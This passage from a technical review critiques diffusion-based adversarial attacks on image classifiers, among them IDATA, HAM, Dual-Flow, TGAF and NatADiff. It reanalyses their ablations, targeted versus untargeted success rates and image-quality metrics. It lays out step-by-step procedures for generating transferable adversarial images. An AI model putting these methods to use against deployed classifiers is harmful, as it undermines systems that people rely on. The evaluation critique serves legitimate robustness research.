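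IDATA also restricts the attack to changing the coarse part of the code. A Haar wavelet transform separates this part, which holds half the sum of each 2 × 2 block, from the fine parts, which hold the differences within each block. Adding 0.4 to a coarse value raises all four entries in the block by 0.2 and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Each entry covers about 8 × 8 pixels, so the smallest change covers about 16 × 16 pixels. Pan and colleagues argue that classifiers respond more similarly to broad structure than to fine texture, so coarse changes should transfer better.

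Their own ablation does not support that argument:

| Reversible steps | Coarse changes only | Misclassification on other networks | LPIPS | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 67.1% | 0.162 | 37.9 GB |
| no | yes | 64.4% | 0.143 | 37.9 GB |
| yes | no | 67.3% | 0.159 | 13.1 GB |
| yes | yes | 65.0% | 0.138 | 13.1 GB |

Restricting the attack to coarse changes lowered the misclassification rate by two to three points and made the pictures look more like the originals. The restricted attack might still transfer better at an equal amount of visible change, but a fair test would have to strengthen it until its LPIPS matched that of the unrestricted attack. The table also shows that reversibility makes a given depth practical but doesn't improve transfer at that depth.

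The full attack makes 20 updates with momentum and adds twice the LPIPS distance to the loss. Pan and colleagues chose a depth of 20 steps because shallower attacks transferred less well and a depth of 24 exceeded their LPIPS limit of 0.14.

The next table gives misclassification rates from the paper's main comparison, averaged over the networks other than the surrogate. These rates are mislabelled as accuracy in the paper's caption. For Inception-v3, the paper's averages also include the surrogate, despite their label, so the figures in that row are averages without it.

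| Surrogate | ACA | DiffAttack | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.5% | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 36.7% | 34.6% | 37.6% |
| Swin-B | 64.2% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B | 55.2% | 53.1% | 56.6% |

IDATA gains two to four points over DiffAttack with about the same LPIPS. Its lead over ACA is smaller, but ACA changes the pictures far more. These gains are modest for four times as many inverted steps, and all come from untargeted attacks. Inverting more steps could matter more when the attacker chooses the class, since an attacker who wants "barometer" may need to change more than surface detail, but it would also make a label flip more likely.

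### Changing the code at every step

DiffAttack, ACA and IDATA each add their change at one noise level and then let the sampler finish without further correction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, argue that small errors build up after such a change and carry the code away from anything the diffusion model was trained on. They compared the model's noise predictions for clean and attacked codes and found that the two drifted apart as denoising continued. Their attack, HAM, makes a small change at every step:

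1. Denoise the current code all the way to a finished picture, and backpropagate the surrogate's loss to the current code.
2. Add momentum from earlier steps, and remove the part of the gradient that lies along the predicted noise.
3. Move each entry of the code by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. The amount is proportional to the noise level, so it shrinks as the picture becomes clean.
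4. Shift and rescale each channel of the code to match the mean and standard deviation of the clean code at that noise level.
5. Take one ordinary denoising step, and repeat from there.

With $n$ for the predicted noise and $g$ for the gradient, step 2 computes

$$g_\perp=g-\frac{g\cdot n}{\|n\|^2}\,n.$$

Moving along $n$ would make the code more or less noisy than the network was trained to handle, while moving at right angles to it should mainly change the content. However, step 3 keeps only the signs of $g_\perp$, which partly undoes the correction. For example, $n=(1,3)$ and $g_\perp=(3,-1)$ are perpendicular, but the signs of $g_\perp$ are $(1,-1)$, and their dot product with $n$ is −2, so the move again has a component along $n$.

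In step 4, if a channel has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.2 after the attack, and the clean channel has 0.1 and 1.0, an entry of 1.5 becomes $0.1+(1.5-0.3)/1.2=1.1$. This keeps the pattern within the channel but returns its overall brightness and contrast to those of the clean channel. An attack that depends on a uniform shift in a channel would lose its effect.

HAM also uses no text prompt, because Wang, Wang and colleagues think prompts introduce conflicting signals. It replaces each cross-attention layer with a second pass through self-attention, so that the image guides its own reconstruction. In DiffAttack's ablation, however, adding the prompt raised the misclassification rate on other networks from 30.0% to 33.5%. Both papers could be right, since a prompt may help an attack find the object even if it makes the denoising less stable.

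Every step begins by simulating all the remaining steps, so the work grows with the square of the number of steps. Starting 10 steps from the end takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 simulated denoising steps, and starting 25 steps from the end takes 325. DiffAttack runs 30 rounds of 5 steps, for a total of 150. HAM starts no more than halfway along the inverted path, which limits both the work and the length of the longest gradient chain. The later gradients pass through only a few steps, so they should be more stable.

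Wang, Wang and colleagues report that HAM improves transfer by 10–20% on ordinary networks and by more than 10.5% on defended ones, while lowering FID by 1.0 to 1.2 and improving LPIPS by 16.7%. Like IDATA's loss, HAM's uses the true class, so these gains are for untargeted attacks.

### Changing the model instead of the code

All of these attacks keep the diffusion model's weights fixed and search for a latent code that produces a misclassified picture. TRAIL, an attack from May 2025, updates the weights for each photograph. This gives the attacker much more freedom, since a network like Stable Diffusion's has hundreds of millions of weights, compared with a few thousand numbers in the latent code. A modified model might therefore produce a picture that looks like the photograph and fools the surrogate even when the original model can't.

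Updating the model's weights weakens the case for using a diffusion prior. Once the weights adapt to the surrogate, the model can learn to produce a pattern that only the surrogate responds to, and the attacker needs something else to keep the picture natural. The attacker also has to repeat the update for every photograph.

### How much does denoising contribute?

An attack on a latent code passes through a denoising network and a decoder. Both tend to suppress fine pixel noise, so either could explain why the attack transfers better than one on pixels.

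Chen, Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack without the diffusion model by optimising the pixels directly, changing each by at most 16. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the misclassification rate on other ordinary networks was 25.5% for this version and 33.5% for DiffAttack without its variance term. On four networks hardened by adversarial training, the rates were 32.0% and 53.1%. The gains of 8 and 21 points could come from the decoder, the denoising or the lack of a pixel limit, because the test changed all three at once.

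ACA's gradient skips the denoising network, so the direction of each update comes only from the surrogate and the decoder. Other networks still misclassify more than half of its images, so an attacker evidently doesn't need the exact derivative of the denoising process for untargeted transfer. But denoising still shapes the finished images and may be why they transfer.

Latent Transfer Attack, from March 2026, drops the denoising network and uses only the image encoder and decoder. In the notation of the common procedure, this is the case $\tau=0$, where $x'=D(z_0+\delta)$. It needs no inversion, prompt or long gradient chain, which removes most of the computation that IDATA and HAM were designed to reduce. Because it optimises the latent code without a diffusion process, any transfer it achieves has to come from the surrogate, the decoder and the rules for updating the code.

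In IDATA, shallower attacks transferred less well, which suggests that denoising helps transfer, at least in that attack. Running the same attack at $\tau=0$ and at greater depths, with the same photographs, surrogate and LPIPS, would show more clearly how much it helps. For a chosen class, the comparison would also need targeted success rates and human labels, since deeper changes could raise the success rate by making the target visible.

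## Diffusion models used inside a pixel-change limit

Unlike norm-bounded attacks, the attacks on latent codes use a diffusion model and have no pixel limit, so either difference could explain why one of them transfers well. Dual-Flow and TGAF help separate the two explanations because both use a diffusion model but keep every pixel within 16 of its original value.

With $T$ for the targeted success rate on unseen classifiers, the two effects are

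$$\begin{aligned}\text{effect of the diffusion model}&=T(\text{diffusion, limit})-T(\text{no diffusion, limit})\\ \text{effect of removing the limit}&=T(\text{diffusion, no limit})-T(\text{diffusion, limit}).\end{aligned}$$

These differences show the effect of the limit or the diffusion model only if the surrogate, the training and the size of the attacking network stay the same. Published comparisons come closer to keeping these constant when they test the limit than when they test the diffusion model.

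In AdvDiff, the diffusion model has to keep the image realistic. Under a pixel limit, the image stays realistic mostly because it must remain close to the original photograph, so the model mainly provides information about what the target class looks like.

Both attacks are generators that learn from many photographs how to change any photograph so that classifiers assign it a given target class. After training, they need no gradients from a classifier. Their main baselines, C-GSP and CGNC, are also generators but contain no diffusion model. C-GSP receives the target class as a one-hot vector, and CGNC receives CLIP's text vector for the class name.

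### How Dual-Flow makes an image

*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of Stable Diffusion. The unmodified copy takes a photograph part of the way towards noise, and a lightly fine-tuned copy brings it back towards the target class. The paper describes both in terms of a velocity $v(x,t)$, the rate at which each entry of the image changes as the noise level $t$ rises from 0 to 1. A noise prediction can be converted into a velocity, so the pass towards noise is close to DDIM inversion in different notation.

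To attack a photograph, Dual-Flow does the following:

1. Take six steps of size $\delta=0.25/6$ with the original model and an empty prompt, using $x_{t+\delta}=x_t+\delta\,v_\phi(x_t,t,\varnothing)$.
2. Take six steps back with the fine-tuned model and a prompt such as "a photo of a barometer", using $x_{t-\delta}=x_t-\delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, where $c$ is the target class.
3. Clip every pixel to within 16 of its original value.

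The published algorithm leaves out encoding the photograph as a latent code before step 1 and decoding the result before step 3.

The attack uses twelve denoising-network steps per photograph and no backpropagation. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023), which introduced the earlier attack Diff-PGD, names the computing resources needed for backpropagation as that attack's major limitation.

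The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which leaves each weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small correction $BA$ that is added to it. Dual-Flow's corrections have rank 16, so for a 640 × 640 matrix, $B$ and $A$ together would have 20,480 numbers, compared with 409,600 in $W$. Fine-tuning therefore preserves most of the model's information about barometers.

### Training on the flow's own output

During training, Dual-Flow runs steps 1 and 2 on photographs from ImageNet. At each step back, it estimates the finished image by following the current velocity all the way to $t=0$, clips the estimate and gives it to the surrogate $f$. The loss is

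$$-\log p_f\big(c\mid\mathrm{clip}(\hat x_0)\big),\qquad \hat x_0=x_t-t\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c).$$

Suppose one entry has a value of 0.30 at $t=0.25$ and a velocity of −0.8. Its next value is about 0.33, and its estimated final value is 0.50. Training then updates the fine-tuned weights and continues from the value of 0.33 that the flow already produced.

The clip also controls which pixels the model learns from. If a pixel starts at 120 and the estimate is 128, the clip doesn't change the estimate, and the gradient passes through. If the estimate is 150, the clip returns 136, and would still return 136 if the estimate changed slightly. The gradient for that pixel is therefore zero, so the loss doesn't move the estimate in either direction.

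Diffusion models normally train on photographs with random noise added, but that would be a poor match for this attack. After one step towards "barometer", the image already contains traces of a barometer, which a randomly noised goldfish does not. Chen, Sun and colleagues compared the alternatives with ResNet-152 as the surrogate:

| Training inputs for the reverse flow | Sampler | Target reached on ResNet-152 | Mean on six other networks |
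|---|---|---|---|
| Its own output, starting from the inverted photograph | deterministic | 92.4% | 70.8% |
| Its own output, starting from a randomly noised photograph | DDPM | 74.6% | 46.0% |
| Its own output, starting from a randomly noised photograph | DDIM | 68.6% | 40.1% |
| Photographs noised to random levels | DDIM | 55.4% | 33.0% |
| Photographs noised to random levels | DDPM | 29.2% | 14.9% |

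More denoising steps helped the versions that trained on their own output and quickly made the others worse, which is consistent with errors building up on unfamiliar inputs. The paper also gives a proof that an update at one step cannot raise the loss at the next. The proof assumes very small steps and smooth functions, but the attack takes six fairly large steps and clips the result, so the ablation is better evidence.

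Every row in the table uses the same pretrained model, surrogate and pixel limit, yet the bottom four all do worse than CGNC, which reaches 58.4% without a diffusion model. Knowledge of the target class evidently helps little unless the model is trained to apply it.

### Dual-Flow's targeted success rates

The main test uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs, eight target classes and either Inception-v3 or ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The victims are whichever of those two networks is not the surrogate, plus five other convolutional networks: Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and VGG-16.

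| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Six other networks | ResNet-152 (surrogate) | Six other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 93.4% | 51.1% | 93.2% | 47.0% |
| CGNC | 96.0% | 52.8% | 95.9% | 58.4% |
| Dual-Flow | 90.1% | 74.0% | 92.4% | 70.8% |
| CGNC, tuned for each target | 98.8% | 70.0% | 98.6% | 68.8% |
| Dual-Flow, tuned for each target | 91.4% | 76.8% | 93.7% | 73.2% |

(The paper gives 76.1% for the last figure, but that average includes the surrogate.)

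These are targeted success rates, since the paper defines success as the victim classifier outputting the chosen class. Several iterative baselines score below 1%, less than the share of clean photographs that ordinary networks misclassify, which is consistent with a targeted measure. Results on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs are within about a point of those for Dual-Flow in the third row. Testing only eight target classes is a bigger limitation, since the other 992 may be easier or harder to reach.

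Dual-Flow does slightly worse than CGNC on the surrogate and much better on other networks, which suggests that it overfits the surrogate less. In the last two rows, each target has its own separately trained version. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this raises CGNC by 17 points and Dual-Flow by only 3, so the gap between them falls from 21 points to 7. With ResNet-152, the gap falls from 12 to 4. A single generator for eight targets needs a lot of capacity, and Stable Diffusion is a very large network, so much of Dual-Flow's advantage may come from its size.

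Training a generator seems to matter more than using a diffusion model. Logit, which optimises each photograph separately, averages only a 3.2% success rate under the same limit with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model and has no pixel limit, did about as badly when given a target, although it was tested with a different surrogate and different victim classifiers.

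### What the pixel limit removes

Chen, Sun and colleagues also tested Dual-Flow's images before the final clip to the pixel-change limit. On the six unseen networks, the average success rate was 94.3% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 94.7% with ResNet-152. The limit therefore lowered success by 20 and 24 percentage points, respectively, with the same model, training and photographs.

This is a cleaner comparison than any between Dual-Flow and a generator without diffusion, but it has two weaknesses. The model was trained with the clip in place, so a version trained without it might behave differently. The more serious weakness is that the unclipped images keep the layout and colours of the photograph while their content moves towards the target class. Some of them may be pictures of the target, and nobody asked people to label them, so part of those 20 points could come from images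 whose correct label has changed.

Clipping reduces large pixel changes to the same size and leaves small ones unchanged. If three pixels start at 120 and the flow changes them to 60, 110 and 200, they become 104, 110 and 136 after clipping. What remains of the barometer therefore mostly shows where the target is lighter or darker than the photograph.

That outline still contains much of the target. Chen, Sun and colleagues stretched the perturbations to the full brightness range and ran them through classifiers without the photograph. Unseen networks classified 72% of the Dual-Flow perturbations made with Inception-v3 as the target, compared with 14% for CGNC. This supports the idea that Dual-Flow adds recognisable features of the target class, while CGNC adds small repeated patterns.

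Recognisable features aren't necessary for transfer, though. VGG-16 assigned the target class to only 3.4% of CGNC's perturbations on their own, but to 52.5% of the photographs that contained them.

The paper also tried a softer way of staying near the photograph, by adding a penalty for leaving the path that the unmodified diffusion model would follow. With the penalty, the average from ResNet-152 dropped from 70.8% to 56.1%. Unlike the clip, the penalty also restrains changes that are already inside the limit.

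### TGAF uses the diffusion model once per class

The diffusion model has a much smaller role in TGAF. Liu, Peng and colleagues designed TGAF to supply the target features they think earlier perturbations lack. They call the completeness of these features "quality" and their amount "quantity".

The test of quality masked the buttons on the trench coat. The test of quantity added sea-lion features to the same picture. ResNet-152 assigned "sea lion" a probability of 0.87, which rose to 0.99 with more of these features. Both tests used one picture and one network, so they show that the features affect a classifier but don't measure transfer between classifiers.

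They then measured both properties in 1,000 adversarial images from each of three generators. Quality is the cosine similarity between the features of a perturbation and the average features of real photographs of the target. TGAF scored 0.67, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for the two older generators. Quantity is the share of the image that Grad-CAM marks as important, and TGAF also scored highest on this measure. The ranking agrees with their view, but the three generators differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison what causes the better transfer.

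TGAF works as follows:

1. Give Stable Diffusion 2 a prompt with the name and a short description of the target class, and save the latent code it produces, an array of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers.
2. Shrink this code to a quarter of the photograph's height and width, and combine it with features of the photograph through a convolution and attention layers.
3. Decode the combined features into an array $o$ and set the perturbation to $\delta=16\tanh(o)$.

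Step 1 happens once per class, before training, and the same map of a barometer is used for every photograph. The diffusion model never processes the photograph or the finished image, so it can't keep the result near the natural-image manifold. TGAF therefore tests only whether what the model has learned about the target is useful.

The $\tanh$ function enforces the limit smoothly. An output of 0.5 changes a pixel by 7.4, and an output of 3 changes it by 15.9. Unlike clipping, $\tanh$ always leaves some gradient, though very little near the limit.

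Training also masks part of the perturbation to increase the quantity of target features. This step, which is unrelated to diffusion, divides the perturbation into a 3 × 3 grid of unequal blocks and sets two random blocks to zero before the surrogate receives the image. If the generator drew the barometer's pointer in only one place, the mask would sometimes remove it, so the generator learns to spread target features over the image.

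On the same six convolutional victims, TGAF reached the target on an average of 68.9% of images with Inception-v3 as the source model and 64.3% with ResNet-152. These averages are 16 and 6 points above CGNC's but below Dual-Flow's. Liu, Peng and colleagues also tested three transformers, on which transfer was weaker. With Inception-v3 as the source, TGAF reached the target on 33.0% of images for ViT-B (CGNC 24.8%), 42.6% for Swin-T (CGNC 28.2%) and 63.3% for Visformer (CGNC 52.4%).

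### Do the ablations isolate the diffusion model?

In a preprint version of the paper, Liu, Peng and colleagues replaced the diffusion model's map with the CLIP text vector that CGNC uses. The table compares this with other changes to TGAF, using averages over the six unseen convolutional networks. A dash means they didn't run the test for that surrogate.

| Version | From Inception-v3 | From ResNet-152 |
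|---|---|---|
| Full TGAF | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| CLIP vector in place of the diffusion map | 62.7% | 59.9% |
| CGNC's masking in place of TGAF's | 59.7% | – |
| No masking | – | 60.0% |
| No attention-based fusion | – | 52.2% |
| CGNC | 52.8% | 58.4% |

The diffusion map adds about six points with Inception-v3 and four with ResNet-152. With Inception-v3, that is less than half of TGAF's lead over CGNC, and the choice of masking matters more. With ResNet-152, it is about three quarters of a much smaller lead, and removing the masking lowers the average by just as much. The size of the masking grid has a comparable effect, since a 2 × 2 grid reduces the average from ResNet-152 to 56.9%, lower than with no masking.

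Those four to six points can't all be credited to the diffusion model, because the CLIP vector both comes from a different model and lacks a spatial layout. A map made by encoding a real photograph of a barometer would have the same shape without requiring a diffusion model to generate anything. Another test could give each class a fixed array of random numbers. If the random arrays worked equally well, the map would be serving only as a larger class label, and it wouldn't matter that it depicts a barometer.

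Dual-Flow has no comparable ablation, since every version starts from Stable Diffusion's weights. The obvious control is to train the same network from random weights, but a small LoRA correction couldn't make a random network useful, so all the weights would have to be trained. That would change the procedure as well as the starting point. A test that needs less compute would keep the pretrained weights and scramble the prompts, so that "a photo of a barometer" was paired with a different target class. If success fell sharply, the attack would be relying on what the model had learned about barometers. Little change would mean that a large pretrained image network is enough, regardless of what it had learned about the target.

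### Whether the bounded images look natural

TGAF's images are no more natural than those of CGNC, a generator without diffusion. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Liu, Peng and colleagues report an FID of 259.9 for TGAF and 244.6 for CGNC, and an LPIPS distance from the original image of 0.199 for TGAF and 0.186 for CGNC. They consider the better transfer worth the loss in naturalness.

They also report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 28.0 decibels for both. This ratio is $20\log_{10}(255/r)$, where $r$ is the root-mean-square change per pixel, so 28 decibels means that $r$ is about 10. The changes use most of the allowed 16 across much of the picture. Pan and colleagues measured an LPIPS of about 0.14 for DiffAttack, which has no pixel limit. The experiments differ too much for a close comparison, and DiffAttack only had to cause any error, but a pixel limit doesn't guarantee a smaller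 visible change.

There are only example images for Dual-Flow. Chen, Sun and colleagues say that the clipped images visibly retain features of the target class, which they consider a strength because it explains the transfer. But a person might therefore notice a faint barometer in the goldfish picture. The diffusion model can't prevent this, because clipping happens after its last step and produces a mixture of two pictures that the model would not have generated. The goldfish probably remains the obvious subject when changes are at most 16, but neither paper includes a test of this with people.

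Both papers' main experiments use the limit of 16, which *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes as relatively easy for strong attacks. Recent work on transfer has moved to 8 and even 4. At 4, the outline of a barometer would have at most a quarter of the contrast allowed at 16. It would be harder for people to see, but an unseen classifier might also fail to recognise it.

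## What the reported success rates measure

Collins and colleagues score NatADiff, and Dai and colleagues score AdvDiff, by counting any misclassification as a success, even though both attacks aim at a specific class. One likely reason is to allow comparison with earlier diffusion attacks, since Dai and colleagues describe all of these as untargeted, and an untargeted attack has no target hits to count.

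The table below lists what each attack aims for and what its paper counts on models the attack didn't use.

| Attack | Aim | What counts as success on unseen models | Targeted success rate on unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff | a chosen class | any error | none |
| NatADiff | a chosen class | any error | none |
| ScoreAdv | a chosen class | undefined, probably any error | none confirmed |
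| SemDiff | a chosen class | any error, on one hardened network | none |
| AdvDiffuser | any error | no transfer test | none |
| ACA, IDATA, HAM | any error | any error | none found |
| DiffAttack | any error | any error | 0.1%, or 3.7% with larger updates |
| AdvDiffVLM | a target sentence | the description mentions the target's main object | 44% to 91% |
| TGAF | a chosen class | the chosen class | 64% to 69% |
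| Dual-Flow | a chosen class | the chosen class | 71% to 74% |

Among the attacks on image classifiers, only DiffAttack, TGAF and Dual-Flow have a clear targeted success rate on unseen networks. TGAF and Dual-Flow limit how much each pixel can change. DiffAttack has no such limit, but it almost never reaches the target class. Dual-Flow also produced unclipped images, but nobody asked people what they see in them. So none of these papers shows that an attack without a pixel limit can make an unseen classifier assign the target class while people still see the true one.

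Huang and Tang list NatADiff at 18.7% on Inception-v3 and 6.6% on ViT-B, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They don't say what the 18.7% counts, so it may not be a targeted rate. They also don't explain why it is far below the 60.1% that Collins and colleagues report for Inception-v3.

### Errors that are not targeted transfer

Suppose an attacker generates 100 pictures of tigers meant to be classified as "toilet paper". The attacker sends them to an unseen classifier and also asks people what each picture shows.

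| What people see | Classifier says tiger | Classifier says toilet paper | Classifier says something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tiger | 46 | 4 | 30 | 80 |
| Toilet paper and no tiger | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing recognisable | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 47 | 14 | 39 | 100 |

The misclassification rate is 53% and the targeted success rate is 14%, but only four of the 100 pictures do what the attacker wanted. Ten of the 53 errors are label flips, and in nine of those the classifier correctly identifies what the picture shows. Another nine errors come from pictures too distorted for anyone to recognise.

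The classifier mistook the remaining 30 tigers for something other than toilet paper. To find out whether the attack caused these errors, the attacker can regenerate the pictures from the same starting noise with the steering turned off. If the classifier still gets 22 of them wrong, steering caused only eight of the errors.

The targeted success rate avoids most of these problems but not label flips. With 1,000 classes, an ordinary mistake or a distorted picture will seldom make the classifier predict a randomly chosen target, but a label flip almost always will. The rate is less reliable when the target is similar to the original class, because a classifier that confuses two breeds of dog will often predict the target without any attack.

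A better measure counts a success only if the classifier reports the target and people see the true class:

$$V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i)=t_i\big)\,\mathbb{1}\big(o(x_i)=y_i\big),$$

where $o(x_i)$ is the label that people give the picture. In the example $V$ is 4%. Subtracting the same rate for unsteered pictures gives the attack's own contribution.

Collins and colleagues point out that an attacker could look through the pictures and discard the flipped ones before using the rest. Here, discarding the 20 flipped pictures would raise the success rate only from 4% to 5%, because 76 of the 80 remaining tiger pictures still miss the target class.

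### How often classifiers fail without steering

In NatADiff's tests, classifiers misclassified 5.7% of photographs, and they may misclassify a far larger share of unsteered Stable Diffusion images. The paper doesn't report the rate for unsteered images, but its results for plain classifier guidance give some idea of it. That method is Collins and colleagues' version of AdvDiff, with random targets and no two-class prompt.

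| Network tested | Surrogate: ResNet-50 | Surrogate: Inception-v3 | Surrogate: ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 32.1% | 34.5% | 33.4% |
| Hardened ResNet | 31.4% | 35.6% | 34.4% |
| Hardened Inception | 33.5% | 39.5% | 34.4% |
| Max-ViT | 30.0% | 32.4% | 31.9% |
| Swin-B | 30.8% | 34.0% | 33.4% |
| DeiT | 32.8% | 35.7% | 36.0% |
| Mean of all eight networks other than the surrogate | 31.4% | 34.5% | 34.2% |

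The three surrogates have very different designs, but the choice between them makes little difference. ResNet-152 should share more weaknesses with ResNet-50 than with a vision transformer, yet it made slightly fewer errors on the images made with ResNet-50. This would be strange if the surrogate's gradient caused most of the errors. About 30% of the images may fool these networks even without that gradient, which would explain the result.

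Two other results support the same conclusion. In these runs the gradient acts only during the last fifth of the diffusion timesteps, and Collins and colleagues note that the finished image hardly differs from the one generated without it. A network that doesn't respond to the faint pattern the gradient adds therefore receives a practically unsteered image. The researchers also averaged each network's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of the image, which tends to disable such patterns. This reduced the error rate of ResNet-50, the surrogate, from 99.6% to 35.2%, close to the rates of the other networks, which barely changed.

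I think the unsteered error rate in this setup is probably close to 30%. It is unlikely to be much higher than the rates in the table, because the attack would then have to correct many mistakes.

If steering never corrects a mistake, an attack with misclassification rate $M$ breaks a share $(M-u)/(1-u)$ of otherwise correct predictions, where $u$ is the error rate without steering. For NatADiff's misclassification rate of 51.8% from ResNet-50, with $u$ at 31.4%, this share is $(51.8-31.4)/(100-31.4)$, or about 30%. That is still a real effect, but this share includes errors of any kind.

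### Changing the strength of the gradient

Collins and colleagues also varied the strength of the surrogate's gradient in the full NatADiff attack, with 50 images per setting. The table gives the misclassification rate on the surrogate and the mean rate across the other eight networks.

| Strength | ResNet-50 | Others | Inception-v3 | Others | ViT-H | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 33% | 46% | 30% | 30% | 29% |
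| 50 | 62% | 40% | 70% | 41% | 38% | 37% |
| 100 | 86% | 47% | 94% | 49% | 52% | 45% |
| 200 | 96% | 63% | 96% | 63% | 86% | 77% |

At the lowest strength, ResNet-50 misclassified 38% of the images made to fool it, while the other networks misclassified between 26% and 38%. With 50 images, each rate has a standard error of about seven points, so there is no clear sign that the gradient had any effect. This again suggests an error rate of around 30% without the gradient. However, the two-class prompt was still active, so these images weren't unsteered either.

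Stronger gradients raise the error rate on unseen networks, so the attack causes at least some of the errors. But some of the increase comes from damaged images. At a gradient strength of 200 with ViT-H, each of the eight other networks misclassified between 70% and 82% of the images, and the inception score fell from 3.9 to 2.9. One would expect such uniformly high error rates if the images were hard to recognise.

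The sweep also suggests how much the main results depend on retries. At a strength of 50, ResNet-50 misclassified 62% of the images in the sweep but 96.9% in the main experiment, which started at the same strength. The paper lists up to five attempts per image for both, but the gap suggests that the sweep used only one. If so, about a third of the main experiment's successes on the surrogate came from retries with a stronger gradient, and these images are also the most likely to transfer or to contain artefacts.

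### Independent tests of generated images

Other researchers have tested classifiers on generated images that nobody had tried to make adversarial. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) used a vision transformer that correctly classifies 88.55% of ImageNet photographs. On 8,610 generated images, it correctly classified an average of 4.16 out of 10 per class. The standard deviation was 3.74, so the classifier did very well on some classes and very badly on others. More specific concepts were somewhat harder, and the paper describes Stable Diffusion as weak on animals. The count includes black images produced by the model's safety filter, which no classifier could identify correctly.

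*How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?* (2022) used 1,862 images from two other generators, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. A classifier with 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet photographs got about 60% of them right, even with lenient scoring that merged similar classes, such as different kinds of clock.

The generator causes some of these errors. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) generated images using only ImageNet class names as prompts and found that some showed the wrong thing. Its example is "papillon", a dog breed in ImageNet but also the French word for butterfly. More descriptive prompts helped. NatADiff also uses only the class name as its prompt for the true class, so it may have the same problem.

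The error rates of roughly 58% and 40% in these tests are higher than the 30% I estimated for NatADiff's setup without steering. The prompts, classes and generators differ, so neither figure can replace a proper control, but both make my estimate look plausible.

The misclassification rate without steering also seems to depend heavily on the generator. AdvDiff used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet's labels, and two of the networks in its transfer test misclassified only 10.0% and 11.8% of its targeted images. Unless steering corrected many mistakes, the rate without it can't have been much higher for those networks. Each paper therefore needs its own control, which is easy to run. It involves generating images from the same prompts and starting noise with the attack turned off, then classifying them.

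### What image-quality scores can show

Papers often use image-quality scores as evidence that an attack hasn't damaged its images. These scores can detect some artefacts, but none of them measures whether the picture still shows the true class.

FID passes generated and real images through an Inception network and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\Big),$$

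with $g$ for generated and $r$ for real. It describes whole sets of images and ignores their labels. If an attack turned every tiger into toilet paper and every roll of toilet paper into a tiger, the FID could stay exactly the same.

FID also depends on the number of images. With the same listed settings, NatADiff scored 66.5 on 2,000 images, 201.1 on 150 and 242.4 on 50. Plain classifier guidance scored better than real photographs, at 48.9 compared with 58.0. This is probably because the set of photographs was smaller, since attacked images are unlikely to resemble ImageNet more closely than ImageNet photographs do.

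The inception score has a more basic problem, because it relies on a classifier's predictions. With $p(c\mid x)$ for the predicted class probabilities and $p(c)$ for their average over all images, it is

$$\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c\mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)\Big).$$

The KL divergence measures how far each prediction is from the average prediction, so the score is high if the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. For example, if a classifier labels one picture of a tiger and one of toilet paper correctly with complete confidence, the score is 2, the maximum for two images. The score is still 2 if it swaps the labels with complete confidence. If it gives each correct label a probability of only 0.6 and the other label 0.4, the score drops to 1.02.

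An attack can therefore change the score by fooling the classifier, even if the pictures look the same to a person. Dai and colleagues noticed that transferability strongly affects the inception score and added other measures for this reason. In Collins and colleagues' study, the highest score for any attack was 47.0, for NatADiff images made with Inception-v3 and similar targets. Inception-v3 misclassified 99.4% of those images. (The network behind the score may have had different weights.)

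LPIPS compares two pictures, so the score depends on which second picture is used. For an attack on a photograph, the natural choice is the original. An image generated from noise has no original, although it could be compared with the unsteered image from the same noise. Dai and colleagues report LPIPS scores of 0.03 for AdvDiff but 0.72 for AutoAttack, a conventional attack that changed each pixel by at most 8. Such a small change should not produce so high a score against the original, so they may have used a different image for comparison. A low LPIPS also doesn't guarantee that the class is unchanged, since a small edit can turn one digit or dog breed into another.

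No-reference scores judge each picture on its own. BRISQUE and NIQE look for unnatural image statistics, and lower is better for both. TReS is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a picture's quality, and higher is better. They don't always agree:

| Images | BRISQUE | NIQE | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 18.1 | 4.6 | 88.6 |
| Plain guidance, ResNet-50 | 11.9 | 4.3 | 81.8 |
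| NatADiff, ResNet-50, random targets | 12.3 | 4.8 | 76.0 |
| NatADiff, ViT-H, random targets | 20.9 | 4.9 | 74.7 |

BRISQUE scores NatADiff's ResNet-50 images as better than real photographs, while TReS scores them as much worse. The artefacts in the ViT-H images clearly worsen the BRISQUE score but barely change the other two. None of the three scores depends on the prompt, so a sharp picture of the wrong object would still score well.

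Dai and colleagues tried to detect label flips using precision, the share of generated images that fall among real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover. Attacking through a GAN called BigGAN lowered precision from 0.95 to 0.81 and raised recall from 0.21 to 0.35, which they interpret as a sign of flips. AdvDiff's recall rose only from 0.73 to 0.75. But recall doesn't use the intended labels either, and it can rise just because the images become more varied.

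### What a human study needs

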